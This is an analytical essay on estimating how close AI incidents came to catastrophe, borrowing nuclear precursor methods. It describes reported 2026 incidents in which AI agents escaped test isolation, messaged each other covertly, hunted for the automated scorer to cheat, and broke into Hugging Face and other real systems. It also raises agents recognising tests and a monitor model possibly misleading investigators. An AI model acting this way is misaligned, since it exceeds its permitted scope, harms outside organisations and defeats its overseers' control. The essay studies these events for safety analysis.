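Attacks are harder to model with an event tree than random faults are, because an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. Suppose a system has ten possible ways out, each with a safeguard that fails independently 1% of the time. A random fault that hits one safeguard gets past it 1% of the time, while an attacker who tries all ten gets past at least one about 9.6% of the time.

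An AI agent can behave more like an attacker than a faulty component. AISI found that its agent, given a difficult objective, kept looking for other routes when one was blocked. Loss of control may therefore have more in common with misuse than a pump failure has with sabotage, which is a reason to analyse loss of control and misuse together. For the same reason, a safeguard's failure rate in ordinary use could greatly understate how often it would fail against an agent that keeps looking for ways around it.

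The harder problem is finding a bottleneck, an event that the different paths to disaster share. The best candidate is a frontier model running outside its developer's control, since theft and self-copying both lead to it. But a person can misuse a model without stealing it, and an AI can sabotage its developer from inside the company. An event on either of these paths might be given a near-zero probability of leading to the bottleneck, just as a risk model that leaves out floods assigns no added risk to a badly placed generator.

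Two end states would probably work better than one, with one for an uncontrolled copy and the other for help with a mass-casualty weapon. Even these would miss some paths, such as sabotage by an AI that never leaves the developer's systems. The NRC set a partial precedent by using two surrogates, each for a different kind of death.

With two end states, analysts could no longer rank all events on one scale. A 10⁻⁴ chance of an uncontrolled copy isn't obviously worse than a 10⁻⁵ chance of completed help with a weapon. To compare them, a regulator would have to estimate the expected deaths from each, the calculation that an early end state was supposed to avoid. It might be simpler to keep two lists, each with its own threshold.

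### What is the AI equivalent of a reactor-year?

A regulator needs a unit of exposure to tell whether a rise in precursors reflects a higher rate or just greater use, and to calculate the risk that a fault adds over time. The conditional probability for a single event can be calculated without one.

Reactor-years are easy to count. One estimate cited by Siu and colleagues uses 15,400 for the whole world. They ignore the time reactors spend shut down because it makes little difference to a rough estimate. But a count of reactor-years treats all plants alike, although recent core damage frequencies for US plants range from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a factor of 25.

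Every possible unit for AI has larger problems. Deployments are easy to count, but a release to ten companies would count the same as a release to 100 million people. Incidents during testing also happen before there is any deployment to count. The number of users makes more sense for misuse, because each user is a potential attacker, but it works badly for loss of control, where one company could run thousands of agents from a single account.

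Agent-hours are the closest equivalent to reactor-years. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, and a developer could count them from its own records. However, a faster model takes more actions per hour, so its risk per hour could be higher even if each action were just as safe. The totals can also be very large. If 10,000 agents ran continuously for a year, they would accumulate 87.6 million agent-hours. At a risk of one in a billion per agent-hour, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be roughly 8%.

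Test runs are the easiest to count because the evaluator starts each one and can keep a full record. But they vary greatly in length and difficulty, and a test may be designed to make a model behave unusually.

### The UK test of 122 runs

AI incident reports rarely give a denominator, but the UK AISI's report does. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026 and published the results in August. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. All 19 came from two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

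| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on how often the institute ran each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the rate might have been about 21%. All 44 runs of the other five models were clean, but this is limited evidence that their rate is zero. Even if those models all had the same rate and the runs were independent, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about 6.6%.

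The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 19 actions were even less independent, since most came from one agent's sustained activity. Counting runs is therefore better than counting actions, though it gives a run with one minor action the same weight as the 34.5-hour episode. Calculating a rate per agent-hour would require the length of all 122 runs, including the uneventful ones.

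These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. The task was to attack a simulated network, and nobody had told the agents not to act against real people. In some runs an error in the prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, although agents sometimes acted outside the permitted scope even with the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and it isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

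The rate also depends heavily on where the count starts. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in follow-up work Anthropic replayed the worst episode from a particular point in its record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% is conditional on the agent having already reached that point, so it is consistent with the much lower 21% for complete runs.

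Anthropic reviewed a far larger set of runs, 141,006 tests in which its models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which they broke into real organisations. That is about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 for unsanctioned actions in the UK test. The rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted only break-ins, while the institute also counted less serious actions. The institute's agents also all had internet access, which Anthropic had meant its tests to block. If, for example, only 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be six in 1,000.

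The number of known events can change too. In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, which had happened in January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026). The UK institute has also been searching its past tests, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that around 40,000 records were scanned. This search could give a better estimate of the event rate in tests, but not in ordinary use.

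Future tests will not be directly comparable with July's either. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. If the next 122 runs produce fewer unsanctioned actions, the reason could be the new controls rather than safer models.

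To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a developer would have to randomly sample its customers' agent sessions, search them as carefully as the institute searched its 122 runs, and publish the number and length of the sessions it checked. Customers might reasonably object on privacy grounds. If the true rate were one in 100,000 sessions, the developer would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

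## Can any AI risk model supply the probabilities?

None of the main AI risk models can yet give a credible probability that a particular AI incident would have ended in catastrophe. The most detailed ones estimate yearly losses from attackers who use AI, and their developers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Experiments can measure some steps towards a catastrophe, but most of the probabilities come from expert judgement.

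### Four kinds of model

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, describes AI risk modelling as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Researchers have tried several approaches.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply the method used for reactors to AI, and they describe two obstacles. The first is that a neural network doesn't divide into parts whose known failure rates engineers can combine, the way a power grid divides into generators, lines and breakers. The second is that an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered, which an event tree drawn in advance would miss.

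Their framework therefore uses bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, which might each cover a factor of ten, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands suit weak evidence, but a cut-off is still difficult to apply. If the threshold were 10⁻⁶, an assessor who placed an event just above it one band too low would still leave the event out.

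*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical estimates from nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The project comes from SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

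*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks and uses phishing as a case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. The paper's variables include attackers' abilities and defenders' precautions, and the output is the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set level of risk. The tables grow quickly as more variables feed into them. If a yes-or-no variable depends on ten others of the same kind, somebody has to supply 1,024 probabilities.

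*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives each AI model a score for its behaviour, then tests whether the score predicts failures in simulated scenarios. The researchers ran 13 AI models through five scenarios in each area of risk, with 20 versions of every scenario, and compared the failure rates with the scores.

| Approach | Main inputs | Output | Check against outcomes | Can it start from an incident? |
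|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bands | Assessors' judgement, test results | Report card for an AI system | Test results help to calibrate it | Not directly |
| Cyberattack models | Crime data, benchmarks, real and simulated experts | Expected loss per year | Rough comparison with known ransom payments | Partly |
| Bayesian network | Test results, threat data, experts | Probability of crossing a risk threshold | Needs comparison with new threat data | In principle |
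| Behaviour score | Measured behaviour | Score for an AI model | Simulated failures | No |

### One ransomware model from start to finish

One of the nine cyberattack models covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage these gangs would do each year if AI were no use to them.

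They began with about 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system. That leaves about ten gangs.

The model assumes that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. That figure draws on three estimates: 150 from a gang's workload, 350 from the known number of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang motivated. The first was given the most weight. The second and third assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, those two estimates would be about 550 and 625.

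The 6.4% comes from a chain of steps the gang must complete, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Once a gang is inside, the later steps are likely to work. For example, the model gives a 90% chance of collecting the data and an 80% chance of encrypting the company's files.

Finally, 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which is $165,000 per successful attack, and recovery costs another $650,000. The total is therefore:

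10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The uncertainty in a single factor can move this a long way:

| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Yearly loss if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10m to $410m |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38m to $256m |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m | $0.3m to $1.5m | $60m to $213m |

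Murray and colleagues also did a rough check of the ransom figures. If every affiliate earned as much as the people in these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The comparison is fairly reassuring about the ransoms, but they make up only a fifth of the modelled damage.

Ransomware is also an easy case, because attacks are frequent and companies survey the victims. Even so, Murray and colleagues found hardly any data on failed attempts. For an AI catastrophe, there would be no such data on either successes or failures.

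### What happens when the gangs have AI

To add AI, the researchers ask experts to imagine a system that can solve a particular task in a benchmark (a standard test), and to estimate how each factor would change. The two benchmarks they use are Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes itself as a preliminary demonstration, tried this earlier with one benchmark and a single probability.

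The benchmarks don't always match what they are used to estimate. The ransomware model uses Cybench to estimate how AI affects the chance that a victim pays. The researchers chose it partly because it includes cryptography tasks, but they acknowledge that neither of the two benchmarks is ideal for ransom negotiations.

In the published results for this model, the total loss with the best AI available in October 2025 ranges from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of almost 200. The most likely value is $103 million. This isn't comparable to the figure without AI, although the two are almost the same, because the figure without AI is a simple product and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.

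The same problem appears in the chain of steps. Multiplying the published most likely value for each step gives an 11% chance of a successful attack, but the most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%. When experts' ranges are lopsided, multiplying the most likely values can give a result far from the most likely value of the product, and Murray and colleagues call this method unsound. An AI precursor programme that built event trees from expert estimates would need each expert's average or full range, and would have to calculate the result separately for each expert.

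### Can the models start from an incident?

The ransomware model allows a simple version of a nuclear precursor calculation. If a gang has completed every step except encrypting the files, the chance of a complete attack is 80%, up from 6.4% when the attempt began.

However, this calculation ignores what the incident reveals about the attacker. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Before an attack, the chance of success at the second step is 50%. Once the attacker has succeeded at the first step, it rises to 82%, because the attacker is probably one of the skilled ones. Nuclear analysts make a similar correction for common-cause failures.

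The ransomware model has no such correction. Murray and colleagues asked for the probability of each step given the one before it, and they say that the resulting network can't be used to infer the chance of one step from success at another. They do allow for one shared cause, since all the estimates depend on how capable the AI is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Allowing for these links is laborious, because five parameters have ten possible pairs and ten parameters have 45.

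A full Bayesian network is better suited to supplying the probabilities, because entering an observation updates the probability of everything connected to it. But the observation has to be one of the network's variables, and a network designed for phishing has no variable for an AI agent leaving its test environment.

The other two approaches describe an AI system in general. A poor behaviour score might justify higher failure probabilities for every incident involving that system, but it doesn't help determine which safeguards remained after a particular incident.

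The cyberattack models also leave out much of what a precursor analysis needs to measure. In these models, attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, so the developer's safeguards don't lower the estimated risk. The models also leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around the developer's safeguards. A precursor analysis would have to split that factor into branches, one for each safeguard.

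The method also estimates expected loss rather than the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 100 attacks that cost $1 million each, or from a 5% chance of a single $2 billion attack. Only the $2 billion attack would be large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's law. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that their method isn't good at estimating rare, extreme losses.

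New kinds of attack are even harder to assess. The models estimate how much AI increases an existing number of attackers and attempts. If a type of attack has never happened, both numbers start at zero, and multiplying them by any amount gives zero, which isn't a useful estimate.

### Probabilities from experiments

An experiment can't measure a one-in-a-million risk directly. Even if an AI agent never caused the outcome in question, researchers would need about three million independent runs to be 95% confident that the probability was below 10⁻⁶.

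An event tree reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose four safeguards stand between an incident and a catastrophe, and researchers test each one 100 times without a failure. Each safeguard's failure probability is then likely to be below about 3%, and the probability of all four failing in a row would be at most about 8×10⁻⁷. Testing the safeguards separately takes 400 runs instead of three million.

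But each safeguard after the first in the tree must be tested with the earlier ones already defeated. Otherwise, the results could miss a shared cause of failure, such as an agent that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well throughout. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about AI systems recognising tests.

The result also depends on how analysts treat an absence of failures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed rates, might assign zero to something that has never happened. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief, would get a small positive number. A cautious analyst could use the top of the plausible range. For 100 clean runs, these three approaches give 0, about 1% (if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand) and about 3%. When the estimates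 are multiplied across four safeguards, the difference between 1% and 3% becomes a factor of more than 80. The 3% estimate would put the incident just below a threshold of 10⁻⁶, and the 1% estimate would put it far below.

The tests behind the behaviour score are too small to supply these probabilities. With 20 versions of a scenario, the lowest failure rate above zero is 5%, and a model that passes all 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The versions also differ only in surface details, so they are a weaker test than 20 separate situations would be. The tests may be enough to show that some AI models fail much more often than others, which is what the researchers wanted to learn.

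Two experiments published in 2026 come closer to measuring a branch of an event tree. In February, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is useful because it comes from people doing laboratory work, not from experts' guesses. But there were only nine successes, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and finishing the tasks is only one of many steps towards a weapon.

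In the other experiment, AISI ran simulated tests on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its release. According to The Next Web, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity were switched off.

This could supply one branch probability, the chance that an agent goes outside its task given that it is in a situation like the test and the filters have failed. An analyst would still need to know the chance that the filters fail, how often such situations arise in ordinary use, and the chance that real defenders would stop the attack. The difference between the two models' percentages is probably more informative than either percentage alone, since a test that exaggerates the behaviour might exaggerate it for both.

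Researchers can also use trials to check a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. For example, if the model had predicted that AI would make novices ten times as likely to succeed, the biology trial would be strong evidence against that part of the model. But some trials aren't feasible. Murray and colleagues give the example of government hackers attacking espionage targets, and point out that a trial can test only AI systems that already exist.

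### Probabilities from experts

For the ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates for this one model, and the process takes weeks or months.

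The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement into account. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, mistakes like these can noticeably affect the result.

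Because experts are scarce, the other eight models use simulated experts. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, five descriptions of security professionals and asked it to answer as each one. On the ransomware model, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

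The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which could be misleading because all five were the same AI model. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and government espionage, their estimates implied that AI available in 2025 lowered the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which removed some of the extreme losses. The apparent drop in risk may therefore come partly from how the simulated experts handled uncertainty.

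Jackson and colleagues also warn that developers could end up judging the danger of AI systems with estimates from similar systems, and that a model might give biased answers if it detected that it was helping to evaluate AI risk. They don't think these problems rule out simulated experts, but they want people to supervise the simulations and check the estimates against known outcomes.

Estimates for biological attacks depend even more on expert judgement, because biosecurity experts mostly have to reason about attacks that never happened, whereas cybersecurity experts can consult records of past ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar method, in which analysts multiply the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in biodefence, and people who can interpret AI benchmarks.

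Loss of control may be the hardest risk to assign a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly. Experts disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will use them. Analysing a specific incident could avoid some of this disagreement, because the analyst would know the system's abilities and how it was used, but experts would still disagree about its tendency to behave dangerously.

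The record of AI forecasts is another reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Errors about progress don't necessarily carry over to branch probabilities, which concern a system that already exists. But experts who underestimate AI may also overestimate the safeguards meant to contain it.

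Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought good general forecasters could match specialists on certain questions. It is not yet clear whether such forecasters could estimate how much an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack.

### Is it worth putting numbers on AI risk?

Supporters of quantification don't usually claim that the present numbers are accurate. Murray and colleagues describe theirs as a starting point, and argue that publishing specific figures lets experts see where they disagree. A critic of the ransomware model can dispute the figure of ten gangs or 200 attempts and recalculate the total, but would find it much harder to correct a statement that the risk is "significant".

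Numbers also let people compare risks and judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Developers' safety policies usually tie precautions to a model's abilities, for example by requiring stronger security once the model passes a certain test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), discuss setting limits on the risk itself. A company could compare its risk estimate directly with such a limit, or use the limit indirectly, for example to decide which abilities should trigger precautions. Without a risk estimate, the company can't tell how much its precautions reduce the risk.

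Jackson and colleagues also see value in building a model before anyone fills in the probabilities, because doing so forces people to write down their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. This seems right, and it would apply to AI incidents. Even a list of the safeguards that remained after each incident would be informative.

Critics worry about false precision. Participants in the same workshop doubted that more detailed models are worthwhile when the data are poor, because the results can depend heavily on assumptions that little evidence supports. Jackson and colleagues accept that a small change in the inputs can sometimes change the answer greatly. A reader who sees "$102 million" may give it more weight than a vague warning, even if the evidence for it is no better.

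One reply is to publish ranges or bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. Another is to build several models with different assumptions and compare their estimates. If the models agree, the estimate deserves more confidence, and if they disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter. But agreement is weak evidence if all the models rely on the same few experts or the same benchmark.

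A third reply is that rankings can be useful even when the probabilities are wrong. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two models that produce different estimates of the yearly damage but identify the same precaution as reducing it most. Of the replies, this is the strongest for choosing between precautions against the same threat, because many of the errors then affect every option equally. It is weaker for ranking different kinds of incident, such as a stolen model and an agent that ignores its limits. Different safeguards would remain after each, so the errors in their probabilities might not cancel out.

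A cut-off needs more than a ranking. Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious, high-end estimates. Their workshop suggested that many current methods instead give estimates closer to a minimum, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A regulator who treated a minimum as a best estimate would leave out events that belonged above the threshold.

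Wide uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a cut-off, as the dispute over the Browns Ferry fire showed. But the two sides in that dispute used similar event trees, while AI researchers haven't agreed on a type of model, let alone on its branches.

AI risk modelers also have little to test their models against. The catastrophes haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues say that near misses and precursors, the obvious substitute, aren't well documented. AI researchers could take failure rates from incident reports, as the first nuclear precursor study did, but the reports would have to record how often each safeguard worked as well as how often it failed.

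## What happens when the calculation is tried on a real AI incident?

For the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the calculation can give a probability of catastrophe anywhere from about one in ten billion to one in 200, because nobody has measured most of the inputs. The NRC's threshold of one in a million falls within that range, so the calculation can't show whether the break-in was a precursor. The calculation for Anthropic's misconfigured tests also lacks a baseline. Simpler rules give answers, but which events count as precursors depends on the rule.

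### The break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave each other messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% of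 those involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, the agents reached the internet, found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own commands on part of the system that processes the site's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

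The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's records, and some of those are probably impossible. METR analysed 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack and found that 97 were looking for information about the automated scorer. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely held them back.

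OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by then. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity in different runs, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

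OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the software service to communicate and probe the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the service crashed on 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the next day.

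One of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If anyone could calculate a conditional probability for the incident, it would make that judgement more precise.

### Four steps from the break-in to an uncontrolled copy

Suppose that the end state is a copy of an OpenAI frontier model on someone else's machines, still running 24 hours after OpenAI first tries to stop it. An analyst following the NRC's method would treat the failures in July as facts. The agents had escaped their isolation, OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack, and Hugging Face's defences had let them in. At least four more steps would have been needed:

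| Remaining step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents try to copy a frontier model and run it elsewhere | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | Assumed |
| They get the model's weights out of OpenAI | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | Assumed |
| The owner of the outside machines doesn't lock them out first | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.99 | Sourced, but from only three cases |
| The copy keeps running for 24 hours after OpenAI tries to stop it | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 0.5 | Assumed |
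| Conditional probability of catastrophe | 9×10⁻¹¹ | 7×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻³ | |

Only the lock-out figure is based on data. Hugging Face locked the agents out, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its own incidents hadn't noticed anything. With two failures in three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 9% to 99%.

OpenAI's response gives a little indirect evidence about the last step. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family by 23 July, three days after it linked its agents to the break-in, and that it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. All of this ran on machines OpenAI controlled. But OpenAI may not have tried to stop all of that work on the first day, so the delay doesn't show that a shutdown takes three days.

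The results span nearly eight powers of ten. The break-in is far below the NRC's threshold for a precursor with the low inputs, qualifies as a precursor with the middle inputs, and would be a significant precursor with the high ones. By comparison, the two controversial estimates for the Browns Ferry fire differed by a factor of about 100.

The four inputs are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation narrows the range to between 2×10⁻⁸ and 3×10⁻⁴, which still spans about four powers of ten, with the threshold in the middle. But the errors may not be independent, because a more capable model would probably be better at both stealing weights and keeping a copy running.

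The table doesn't count the unexplained stop on 12 July as a safeguard. The stop may well have limited the attack, but without knowing what caused it, an analyst can't estimate how often it would fail to happen. Assuming an even chance of it happening again would halve all the results, a small change compared with the rest of the uncertainty.

The agents' willingness to go further affects the result much more. If every other input stays at its middle value, changing this one moves the result from 7×10⁻⁸ to 7×10⁻⁵. METR's evidence on it is mixed. One agent refused to join the attack, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. But many agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the others, which suggests they could pursue a shared project well beyond their assigned tasks.

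METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this. An answer would supply one of the most important missing probabilities, though the security of the weights would still be uncertain.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's incidents look more like a degraded condition at a nuclear plant. The models in its cybersecurity tests were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by the company and its testing partner had left a connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems, mostly while treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute opened its connection deliberately. Only Anthropic's open connection is therefore a fault of the kind that ΔCDP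 measures.

Calculating ΔCDP requires knowing how long the fault lasted. Anthropic first dated the earliest incident to April, and it stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. Members of Congress therefore put the time without detection at roughly three months in a letter to the company, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic later added an incident from January, which roughly doubles the minimum duration. The fault could be older still, because these are the dates when a model used the connection, and somebody may have left it open earlier.

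The analyst also needs the yearly probability of catastrophe with the connection open and with it closed, but Anthropic has not published a model that gives either number.

The nearest thing is a verbal rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as "low", up from "very low" in February. Suppose the two ratings mean 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per year, and that the fault explains the whole difference. Over 100 days it would have added:

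(10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × (100/365) ≈ 2.5×10⁻⁵

If the ratings mean 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ instead, the result is 2.5×10⁻⁷, which is below the precursor threshold. Both translations of the ratings into numbers are invented. The ratings cover the company's models in general, so there is no reason to think the fault accounts for the difference between the two ratings. The risk report that contains the August rating covers the period to 15 July, about a week before Anthropic started the review that found the fault.

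Counting break-ins avoids this problem. The four incidents involved seven test runs, counted here as one break-in each. If none of these break-ins would have happened with the connection closed, the fault added seven times the probability that one break-in leads to an uncontrolled copy. The result is 7×10⁻⁹ if that probability is 10⁻⁹, 7×10⁻⁷ if it is 10⁻⁷, and 7×10⁻⁵ if it is 10⁻⁵. These probabilities are again assumed, and the results fall on both sides of the threshold.

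Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened in properly isolated tests. It later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as bad as these four. But most of those records aren't from tests that asked a model to attack something, so they can't show what the same models would have done in the same tests with the connection closed. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, so the baseline isn't necessarily zero.

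This gap has a relatively small effect on the result. If three of the seven break-ins would have happened anyway, the result would fall by less than half, while a wrong guess about what a break-in leads to could change it by a factor of 10,000. The missing baseline for catastrophe itself is a more serious gap.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports the NRC's practice of ignoring successes. An internal research model had stopped attacking a company when it realised that the company was real. Anthropic replayed the incident from different points, and in most of the replays the model continued the attack, so an analyst would have been wrong to count its restraint as a reliable safeguard.

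### When the agents are copies

Nuclear analysts worry about two generators failing for the same reason. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents acted for similar reasons because nearly all were the same model. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in.

Suppose that each of the 700 attacking agents had a 1% chance of trying to copy a frontier model. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would try would be 99.9%. If they all made the same choice, it would be 1%. The middle estimate in the event tree uses 1%. Assuming independence instead would make the result about 100 times higher, or 7×10⁻⁴.

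Shared behaviour can therefore make an attempt less likely, unlike shared causes of failure among a plant's generators, which make an accident more likely. But if hundreds of agents joined the same attempt, it would be more likely to succeed, so the overall effect is unclear.

The nuclear comparison is closer when one AI model monitors another, as in the mode OpenAI recommends, where a second model reviews risky actions. The two models might share a blind spot. METR had a similar problem because it needed GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the enormous records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

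AI developers can measure shared failures much faster than the NRC, which needed decades of plant records. A developer could put 1,000 copies of a model in the same situation, count how many misbehaved, and check how many of those a second model caught. This wouldn't reveal every shared weakness, but it would be better than assuming that the copies fail independently. Developers can also use safeguards that don't depend on an AI model's judgement, such as network controls.

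### When a failure isn't random

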